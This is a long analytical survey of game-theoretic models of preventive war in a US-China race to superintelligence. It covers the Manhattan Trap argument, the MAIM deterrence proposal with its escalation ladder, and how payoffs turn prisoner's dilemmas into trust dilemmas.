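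In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, power shifts on its own, as it might through economic growth. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in military strength. A state can forgo the investment if it expects it to provoke an attack. They find that if the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to present its rival with a fait accompli.

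The two-period example can show both effects. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the states otherwise divide everything according to their strength. A leader that makes no bid for dominance gets half of everything, or 2. If it makes a bid that would raise its chances to 0.95 and the laggard notices, war follows and the leader expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9, so it would do better to hold back. If the laggard doesn't notice, the leader gets 0.5 today and 2.85 later. With these numbers, the bid is worth making unless the laggard's chance of noticing it in time exceeds 93 percent.

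The laggard can work this out too, so it may attack on suspicion. If it thinks the probability that a bid is under way is *s*, it attacks when *s* × *d*(*q* − *p*) > *p*. In this example, it attacks when *s* is above 37 percent, even if the leader has offered it all of today's prize. It will therefore sometimes attack a leader that was not making a bid. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that states may strike without conclusive evidence. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programs that turned out not to exist, is an example. How visible a bid for superintelligence would be is disputed.

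Uncertainty about the size of a power shift has a milder effect. Most models of the commitment problem assume that states know in advance how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate the shift from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but fewer than the older models predict. This uncertainty might reduce the risk of war less in an AI race than in other rivalries, because a government that extrapolates from the past would at first underestimate an intelligence explosion. It might then revise its estimate all at once, with only weeks left to act.

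A leader that fears attack can try to make its rival less afraid of the future. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, other states expected a country that won territory to let them gain some too. In the two-period example, the leader would have to share enough technology or computing power to keep its own chance of winning at two-thirds or lower, which is a large concession for a country that is about to win.

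*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could instead credibly promise not to trample its adversaries. This would be hard if they were very confident that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it against them, though it might be possible with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. The paper considers it more realistic that adversaries would be unsure, in which case the United States would only have to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. In the example that level is 37 percent, so a laggard whose suspicion stands at 50 percent would need only enough reassurance to bring it below 37 percent.

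### Fearon on the AGI race

Thirty years after his article, Fearon wrote about the AGI race in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. Fearon asks whether AGI could give one country a military leap large enough to justify panic in the others. He thinks this is unlikely. He does not use his model of preventive war in the chapter.

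Fearon bases his argument on how nuclear weapons have already changed war. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

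Fearon does not expect AGI to change this. An attacker trying to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once would have to find and hit submarines and mobile launchers, tell real weapons from decoys, and get thousands of steps right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. Missile defense would face similar problems, and a rival could get around it by smuggling bombs into the defender's country in advance.

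In terms of the two-period example, Fearon doubts that *q* would come anywhere near 0.95 against a nuclear power. A nuclear-armed laggard keeps its most frightening threat even if the rest of the military balance shifts, so it has less reason to fear the later peace. He concludes that a sudden first-mover advantage is too unlikely to warrant intensive arms racing or "preemptive attacks". He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. But he warns against assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary.

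In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller replies to this argument by stressing that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as states now deploy them, and that the rush to restore them could be dangerous. His argument is therefore strongest once states have had time to adapt, and less reassuring about the first months after a breakthrough, when a laggard would be most afraid.

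### What states can do in models of the AI race

The racers are states in several formal models published since *Racing to the Precipice*. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe let states choose how much safety to give up for speed, much as Armstrong's teams do. In the model, a state that falls behind can take greater risks with its own technology, but it cannot damage its rival's.

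Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each of two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives the smaller amount *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both. A country gains by being the only one to accelerate if

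(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With an *A* of 100, a *B* of 20 and an *x* of 0.2, the left side is 24. If *c* is 10, accelerating is better for each country whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 40, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would still follow the other because it would incur *c* anyway. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It has the form of a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to race only if the other does.

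War appears in the model only as part of *c*, which covers great-power conflict, accidents and misuse. War harms both countries equally, and neither chooses it. In a repeated version of the model, a country can punish a rival for accelerating, but only by accelerating too.

Adding the option to attack could remove the incentive to accelerate. Let *c* be 10 again, and suppose that a country can respond to its rival's acceleration with an attack. If the attack succeeds, the attacker wins the race at the baseline pace, and the country that accelerated gets 20. Without the threat of attack, accelerating alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74, compared with 60 if both hold back. A 26 percent chance of a successful attack is enough to lower the value of accelerating alone to 60.

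The threat also has to be believable. Instead of attacking, the threatened country could accelerate too, which is worth 50 to it. Attacking is better only if its chance of success is above 32 percent, or above about 60 percent if retaliation would lower the country's payoff by 20. If an attack had a 40 percent chance of success and would bring that much retaliation, the threat would deter a rival that believed it, but a rival that made the same calculation would expect the country to accelerate instead.

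In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, models a race that is already under way. Tan uses "preemption" as economists do, to mean deploying a technology before a competitor does, not attacking the competitor. The only attack in the paper is a nuclear first strike, which Tan analyzes as a contrast to the AGI race.

For the nuclear case, let *V* be the value of a successful strike, *I* the cost of launching it, π the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can retaliate, and *D* the damage from retaliation. Striking is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*. Holding fire is worth 0, because Tan assumes that a state that does not strike survives. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if *V* exceeds

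(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

If *I* is 10 and π is 0.5, this threshold is 120 when *D* is 100 and 1,020 when *D* is 1,000. More destructive weapons make a first strike harder to justify, which is the usual logic of nuclear deterrence.

In the AGI race, *V* is the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* the damage that an unsafe AGI does to each side. The state that deploys first again expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, if the loser gets no share of the prize. Holding back no longer keeps a state safe, because its rival will deploy an equally risky AGI instead, so holding back is worth −(1 − π)*D*. This term is in both payoffs and cancels out, so the threshold for *V* is *I*/π, or 20, however large *D* is.

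Suppose that *V* is 60 and *D* is 100. Deploying is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and waiting is worth −50. Each state would therefore rather deploy than let its rival deploy, even though it expects its own system to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20 to 120, and if *D* is 1,000 it extends to 1,020. If a state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the threshold falls as *D* rises, so a worse possible disaster gives the state more reason to deploy first.

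A laggard in this model can deploy early or wait, and someone deploys either way. An attack might prevent that. Suppose an attack subtracts 10 from the laggard's payoff and has a 60 percent chance of ending the race for both sides, and that the rival deploys if it fails. When *D* is 100, attacking is worth −30, the same as deploying. When *D* is 1,000, attacking is worth −210, compared with −480 for deploying and −500 for waiting. The size of the disaster would again affect the laggard's choice, with a larger disaster favoring attack.

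One of Tan's remedies is a treaty under which the winner pays part of its gains to the others after it has succeeded. If the loser were sure of half the prize, neither side would gain by going first. But the treaty faces Fearon's commitment problem, since a state that dominates all its rivals could refuse to pay them. It would work better if states transferred the shares before anyone won.

Tan also expects reliable monitoring to calm the race only while AGI is far off. A laggard that sees its rival is close may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. Debs and Monteiro found that perfect visibility prevents war, because a state will not make a bid if it knows its rival would see it and attack. In Tan's account, the laggard can also see its rival's progress but has no way to stop it.

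## The view that racing defeats itself by inviting attack

If a laggard can attack the leader, leading becomes dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, and Gideon Futerman of Oxford University used this to argue against racing at all. A month earlier, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman thought such a program would give China and Russia a reason to attack it, and that the United States would be safer if neither side raced.

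### What the racers assume

Katzke and Futerman take two premises from advocates of racing, without defending either, and try to show that racing is a mistake if those premises are true.

One premise is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state to have it, which is close to what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage. That state's military power would have to increase suddenly, because if it grew gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, or would see the advantage coming and intervene. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

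The other premise is that states are fairly rational, know what superintelligence could do, and care above all about survival. Scholars of international relations call this outlook defensive realism, and it can justify racing even at great risk. In the paper's example, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will therefore build. The example leaves out war. If the government also thought that building had more than about an 11 percent chance of provoking a ruinous war, its total risk from building would exceed 20 percent, and it would do better to hold back.

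Anyone who rejects the premises can ignore the conclusion, but also gives up the usual case for racing.

### Why a rival would attack

China's security depends on its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An American project that would remove this ability threatens China's survival, whatever American leaders intend. Americans' public statements make this worse. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hopes for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

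Because an all-out nuclear war would be about as bad for China as an American superintelligence, the paper concentrates on limited attacks on data centers and chip plants, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. China might expect such an attack to stay limited, because the United States would not want a nuclear war either. The attack would only have to remove the American lead, but it would have to come before the project succeeded, because on the assumptions behind racing nothing could deter the United States afterward. The paper calls this a preemptive attack, but the usual term is "preventive".

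This gives China a motive, but whether it would act depends on how it expects the United States to respond, and the evidence on that is thin. Katzke and Futerman mention that Russian military planners have suggested limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear buildup has cast doubt on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to force. Neither nuclear example concerns data centers. The argument also requires the advantage to arrive too suddenly for other states to match, but the project to look threatening early enough for a rival to attack it. It relies on the project's size to give that warning.

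Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give another reason to take the motive seriously. They describe the racing view as advising a state to slow its competitors and to avoid anything that slows its own progress. If officials in Beijing thought like the racers in Washington, they would already be looking for ways to hold back the American project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and find it most plausible where the commitment problem is worst.

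### Three ways to race safely, and a problem with spies

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject each of them.

The United States' rivals might not have realized what superintelligence could do, in which case they would have no reason to attack. They would not be racing either, so the United States would have no reason to race unless it expected them to start later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this possibility in their account of the racing view, which requires only that some other state is likely to race in the future. A head start gained while rivals were inattentive could be worth having, but it would be safe only until they noticed, and a national superintelligence project would probably attract their attention.

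The United States might instead try to hide its progress. According to the paper, this is unlikely to work, because China could watch the project's energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. The paper also gives this visibility as a reason for hope that an agreement could be verified.

Finally, China might think its chance of winning the race was good enough to make war unnecessary. This requires a very close race, in which both countries put nearly everything into speed. Advocates of racing such as Aschenbrenner want a comfortable lead, partly so that the United States can use some of it to work on safety, but such a lead would also give China the strongest reason to attack.

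Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal research and model weights, the American project helps China keep up, much as the original Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union. But China may turn to force if the United States keeps the spies out, because it would lose its easiest way of keeping up. Tight security could also concentrate the project in a few places, which a single attack could destroy, and it might drive away talented researchers. Some leakage could in principle keep China close enough not to attack, but that would bring back the close race and its dangers.

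### The payoff table

Since racing is so dangerous, Katzke and Futerman argue, the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. They print this table:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

To cooperate is to hold back, and to defect is to race. By the usual convention, which the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) follows, the first number in each cell belongs to the player whose choices label the rows. If so, a state that held back against a racer would get 2 and the racer would get 0. Holding back would be better whatever the rival did, and nobody would need to trust anybody. The table is a trust dilemma, as the paper's text describes, only if the first number is the column player's. A state's own payoffs are then:

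| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If both states hold back, one that switches to racing gets 2 instead of 10. If both race, one that stops gets 0 instead of 1. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

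10*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > 1/9.

A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but it illustrates their claim that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a matching table for the racing view, with 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trusting the other to hold back doesn't help. The two tables rank the outcomes differently only in whether racing alone beats joint restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* ranks racing alone below joint restraint because of three dangers: attack, losing control of the AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country.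 The paper does not say how much each danger contributes.

### How much depends on the numbers

None of these payoffs is a measurement, and neither are the ones that follow. They are illustrations that show what the argument requires.

Suppose that racing alone would be worth 20 if nobody attacked, because the racer would dominate the world, and that the other payoffs stay the same. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. If *a* is the chance that a successful attack leaves the lone racer at −10, racing alone is worth 20 − 30*a*, which is less than 10 when *a* is above one-third. The threat of attack then turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a trust dilemma.

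| Chance of a successful attack | Value of racing alone | Trust needed before holding back is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 11 | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 8 | 33% |
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 60% | 2 | 11% |

If the chance of a successful attack is 60 percent, the value of racing alone is 2, as in the paper's table. So if attack were the only danger, the rival would have to be more likely than not to attack and succeed to produce the paper's payoffs. With the other two dangers included, the argument would hold at a lower chance of attack.

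The payoff for holding back alone also matters. In the paper's table it is 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for joint racing. But on the racers' premises, a state that holds back alone ends up at its rival's mercy, which a defensive realist counts as a worst case. If that payoff were −100, the state would need to be 93 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, even if racing alone were worth only 2. The game would still be a trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that what a state gains by breaking a joint pause determines whether the game is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma, however bad losing would be. But verification would have to be very good. Katzke and Futerman can reply that joint racing would probably end in disaster too, so the two payoffs are close, but a government that thought it had an even chance of winning the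 race would disagree.

The table also omits the value of an attack to the attacker. A state that has held back alone gets 0 if it does nothing, so it will attack only if it expects to get more than 0. If it expects more than 1, it would rather hold back and attack than join the race, even against a rival that is certain to race. Restraint is then best whatever the rival does, and trust is unnecessary. A trust dilemma that rests on the threat of attack therefore needs an attack worth between 0 and 1 to the attacker. If holding back alone is worth −100, the range runs from −100 to 1, and the threat is much easier to believe, because the fear of holding back alone that makes states slow to trust each other also makes them more willing to attack.

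Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, offer a more detailed model in which states can pause or race but not attack. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of an AI disaster, in which both states lose *C*. Under their formulas, when the two states are equally capable and there is little technological uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 the game is a trust dilemma, and above about 8.9 both states pause.

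Adding an attack to this model changes the first of these results. If *C* is 1, each state expects 0.5 from a joint pause. A state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time and expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.57, so it races. If a successful attack would leave it with 0, a 13 percent chance of such an attack makes pausing better. This is much lower than one-third because racing alone has a smaller advantage over pausing here. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The table in *The Manhattan Trap* treats both states alike, so it cannot show this.

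### If rivals doubt the advantage, or the attack would fail

The one-third in the first example is the chance that a rival attacks and that the attack works. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the rival believes in the advantage and attacks, and half of such attacks would succeed. The combined chance is 30 percent, racing alone is worth 11, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. (This ignores the damage from a failed attack, which could be large if it started a war.)

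If both states doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, a state gains less by racing alone and is less likely to be attacked for it, so neither has much reason to race or to fight. The argument is weaker if only one of them has doubts, because the state that believes in the advantage could race and expect to finish before its rival became alarmed enough to attack.

An attack that is likely to fail could make matters worse. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that a state can prevent a rival's strike by reaching superintelligence before it happens, so the threat of attack encourages states to move faster. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China and finds that cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries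 to sabotage each other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes competition and instability worse. Root finds room for cooperation after including risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

Root's result does not directly refute Katzke and Futerman's argument, because attack plays a different role in the two arguments. In Katzke and Futerman's, a rival attacks a state that races and leaves alone a state that holds back, so the threat of attack gives states a reason to hold back. If a rival would sabotage a state's AI projects in either case, the state gains no safety by holding back. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works only if rivals can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development and attack only the superintelligence project.

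Shared harm cancels out in Tan's model, but a loss that falls only on the state that deploys, which Tan calls private liability, can stop it from deploying. In the example where deploying was worth −30 and waiting −50, a private loss of more than 20 would be enough. An attack on the racer's data centers could impose such a loss, but a general war could not if it would follow no matter which state deployed first. The threat of a narrow attack may thus discourage racing more than the threat of a catastrophic war, as long as the attack stays narrow.

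### Would states really start a preventive war?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to this question with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026. The three risks are that a rival overtakes the United States, that the race leads to war, and that humans lose control of AI. Its claims about war are more cautious than those in *The Manhattan Trap*.

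They argue that a state might not attack because it doesn't believe in superintelligence, because a rival's program is hard to eliminate, or because an attack could lead to nuclear war. They add that training an AI model looks harmless, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over it. An army massing at the border is an obvious threat, but a government that bombed a data center would have to persuade its own people and its allies that a computer program had been about to end their independence.

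But states that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis, and this could happen even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. If one side had secretly broken into the other's systems, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

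The most concrete route to war in the paper is a crisis over Taiwan. The island's disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. Because of Taiwan's chip plants, an AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis there more likely to end in war. That war could start without anyone deliberately choosing to bomb a data center. This scenario is easier to believe than a sudden attack, but it is less useful as a deterrent to racing, because a state that gave up superintelligence could still face a Taiwan crisis.

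The paper concludes that the effect of superintelligence on international relations is very hard to predict. This conclusion supports the claim that racing raises the risk of war, but it does not establish that the risk is as high as one-third, or even 13 percent.

Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that the race has begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which suggests that it has not fully committed to racing either. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If that is right, the present resembles the first of Katzke and Futerman's three conditions, in which rivals have not woken up to the importance of superintelligence.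 An American crash program would face little danger of attack at the start, but it would create that danger by convincing China that superintelligence was worth racing for or fighting over.

Both papers recommend cooperation over racing. Katzke and Futerman want a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects, which they think states could tell apart from civilian AI and monitor with satellites, whistleblowers and outside auditors. They see little need to enforce it with the airstrikes that Yudkowsky proposed, because a state with even limited trust in its rivals would have no reason to cheat. They write that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough" once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be.

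## The view that mutual threats of sabotage can restrain the race

Katzke and Futerman saw the danger of attack as a reason for states not to race. A few months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy on the same danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that states should leave their AI projects exposed to each other's sabotage, so that none dares to bid for dominance. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

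### Why any superintelligence would alarm a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state faces two dangers when a rival approaches superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the system, which may then endanger everyone, or it may keep control and be able to use the system against the state. Either outcome threatens the state's survival, so it doesn't have to work out which is more likely before deciding to stop the project. They conclude that states will disable such projects, and that a government that expects this has little reason to start one.

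In this argument, the risk of losing control of AI gives more states a motive to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that even the racer's allies, who might not fear conquest, would have reason for alarm. States that cannot win the race also have a motive. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that accompanied the paper, gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting superintelligence first but would not stand by while the United States got it.

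In the earlier example, a trailing state with a 30 percent chance of winning expected −110 from racing on, so an attack was worth 66 to it, more than the 50 it would lose by attacking. A state with no chance of winning expects −200, so the same attack is worth 120. The weakest competitor therefore has the most reason to attack, though it may also be the least able to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a lab that goes from about 200 human researchers to 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. In theory, that is the labor of ten million people, although the AI researchers would all have to share the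 lab's chips.

Hendrycks expects only some dangerous abilities to provoke sabotage. An AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons threatens both superpowers, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But an AI that can find submarines and mobile missile launchers threatens whichever superpower doesn't have it.

### A description and a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM is already the default, because sabotage is so easy that a bid for dominance would fail whether or not anyone had planned for a standoff. They also argue that governments should deliberately make the standoff stable, since it could otherwise end in war.

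They have stated the descriptive claim with varying strength. The paper's abstract presents MAIM as the situation AI superpowers are already in. In TIME, they wrote that they "expect it will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. In the podcast two weeks later, Hendrycks described MAIM as "where the world might be at later" and doubted that China had yet thought about it.

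These statements are consistent if "the default" means only that the projects are vulnerable to sabotage. A data center can be easy to sabotage even if nobody is considering it, but that vulnerability doesn't deter a government that has never thought about it. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, MAIM works only if the main actors already believe in it, and by Hendrycks's own account they did not in March 2025.

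By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were distinguishing a default of "unstructured preemption" from the more stable arrangement they proposed. Evidence that they describe the default correctly therefore does not necessarily support their proposal. A wave of attacks on AI projects would confirm that states are willing to sabotage their rivals, but it would also mean that deterrence had failed. And if states would not otherwise attack each other's projects, urging them to threaten such attacks would create a new danger.

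The authors deny advocating attack. They say they are describing what frightened governments would do and suggesting how to limit the harm. The op-ed in TIME goes somewhat further, calling for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and make clear that it will act against any destabilizing project.

### From espionage to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways of stopping a project from least to most severe in an escalation ladder. States begin with espionage, which does no damage, to learn what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable. If they find something alarming, they can turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to subtly disrupt training, and the paper gives Stuxnet as an example. The next step is an overt cyberattack, which does visible damage, for instance to a data center's power or cooling, and the victim knows it has been attacked.

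Strikes on data centers are the next level up, though the paper describes them as probably unnecessary. The highest level is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

The lower steps matter because a state loses little by taking them. For the losing state with a 30 percent chance of winning, a strike is worth 66 − 50 = 16. If covert sabotage has only a 20 percent chance of ending the race, and the state loses 5 by trying it, sabotage is worth 0.2 × 110 − 5 = 17, slightly more than the strike. The state can also try sabotage first and strike only if it fails, which is worth 17 + 0.8 × 16, or about 30, assuming that the failed attempt doesn't alert the victim.

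Hendrycks and Khoja add that if two governments have failed to agree on what is unacceptable, one can use a mild, early act of sabotage to warn the racer that it has crossed a line and that worse may follow. If engineers mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, the sabotage delays the project but gives its government no reason to stop.

### Why the authors think projects cannot be shielded

MAIM fails if a state can build superintelligence somewhere its rivals cannot reach. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can do this without unacceptable delay and expense. Data centers above ground have no reliable defense against hypersonic missiles, so a state would have to bury one to protect it. They estimate that building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, adding several years, and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

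Much of the money spent on putting the world's largest supercomputer under a mountain would otherwise buy chips. Engineers would have to remove its heat from underground, and replacing its chips would be logistically very difficult every time. The rock would not stop hackers or disloyal employees. A rival could sabotage the site during the long construction, or threaten targets elsewhere until work stopped.

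The delay is probably the strongest part of this argument. If an ordinary data center takes two years to build, an underground one takes six to ten. A state with a six-month lead would lose it long before the underground center was running. Rivals would also see the construction, and Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that a rival might be willing to attack before the center was finished, while it still could stop the project.

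Tighter information security is the other way to shield a project. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that securing American labs against a superpower's spies would take many years and make the labs less competitive. A large share of their top researchers are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through relatives at home, and he doubted that the labs could dismiss them or move the whole workforce into secure facilities. He also thought that successfully securing the labs would be destabilizing, because a rival that could no longer spy on them would have to guess what they were doing.

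The case against shielding is about today's projects, which depend on very large data centers and companies with weak security. How much damage an attack would do to such a project is a separate question.

### Making the standoff safer

The proposal's main practical recommendations are its stabilizing measures. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, as nuclear powers once did. Each side should know that the other is ready to disable a dangerous project and roughly how the sabotage would begin. A government that finds malicious code in a power station could then recognize it as a warning about an AI project rather than mistake it for the start of a war.

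Governments should also build up their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. They should keep AI chips away from reckless regimes and extremist groups, since a threat works only on people who weigh the consequences.

Building data centers far from cities would limit the deaths if deterrence failed. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities, a practice known as city avoidance. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he wanted something similar for data centers and the power plants that supply them.

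Remote siting can also make an attack more attractive by making retaliation milder. In the example of the losing state, an attack that costs 50 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 45 percent. If milder retaliation lowers the cost to 20, the threshold falls to 18 percent. This makes the threat easier to believe, which helps deterrence, but it also gives a government less reason to hold back when it wrongly thinks its rival is making a bid for dominance.

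States would also have to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, which is as important here as it was for Katzke and Futerman. The same kind of data center can be used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions, and a rival that can't tell which is happening may attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand access, so they need not rely on spies.

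The model for such access is the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations. For AI, the authors suggest that another AI system could inspect the code and commands at a site and report only whether the project had kept to its limits, without revealing trade secrets or classified work. The host would have to trust that the inspector was not a spy, and the rival would have to trust that the host had not tampered with the inspector. The authors call the idea speculative. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and his co-authors likewise list help with monitoring arms control among the ways AGI could make peace easier.

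Finally, states would agree not to harden their data centers, by analogy with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A nuclear power that could shoot down most incoming warheads might think it could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. Missile defense could therefore make war more likely, and the treaty limited how much the United States and the Soviet Union could build. A fortified data center would have the same effect under MAIM, since its owner could race without fear of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortification is a bad investment, but even a rumor of it could convince a rival that it had to act soon.

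The precedents show that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but also that such agreements can end. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Treaty on Open Skies in 2020. A state that left an AI agreement would still need years to bury its data centers, which would give its rivals some warning. It could improve its cyber defenses with much less notice.

Other writers want deterrence to protect AI projects from attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses MAIM alongside a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks American AI systems. It proposes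 detailed, mostly secret rules to guide officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement to warn adversaries.

Both proposals raise the cost of attack, but MAIM requires that cost to be low enough for the threat to be credible. If sanctions raised the cost of covert sabotage in the example from 5 to 25, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. A government could combine them with MAIM only by not retaliating against attacks on bids for superintelligence, and a president would find it hard to announce that some sabotage of American companies was acceptable.

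### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes MAIM as a modern analogue of MAD, which it credits with preventing nuclear war between the superpowers for four decades. In both cases, rivals who remain vulnerable to each other have a reason for restraint. But Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the two threats work differently.

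| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat deters | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence |
| When a state carries it out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it does | Destroys the attacker's society | Disables the project |
| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive the attack | Timely intelligence and a way to reach the project |
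| What would undermine it | Missile defense | Secret or hardened AI projects |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Until states agree on something more stable |

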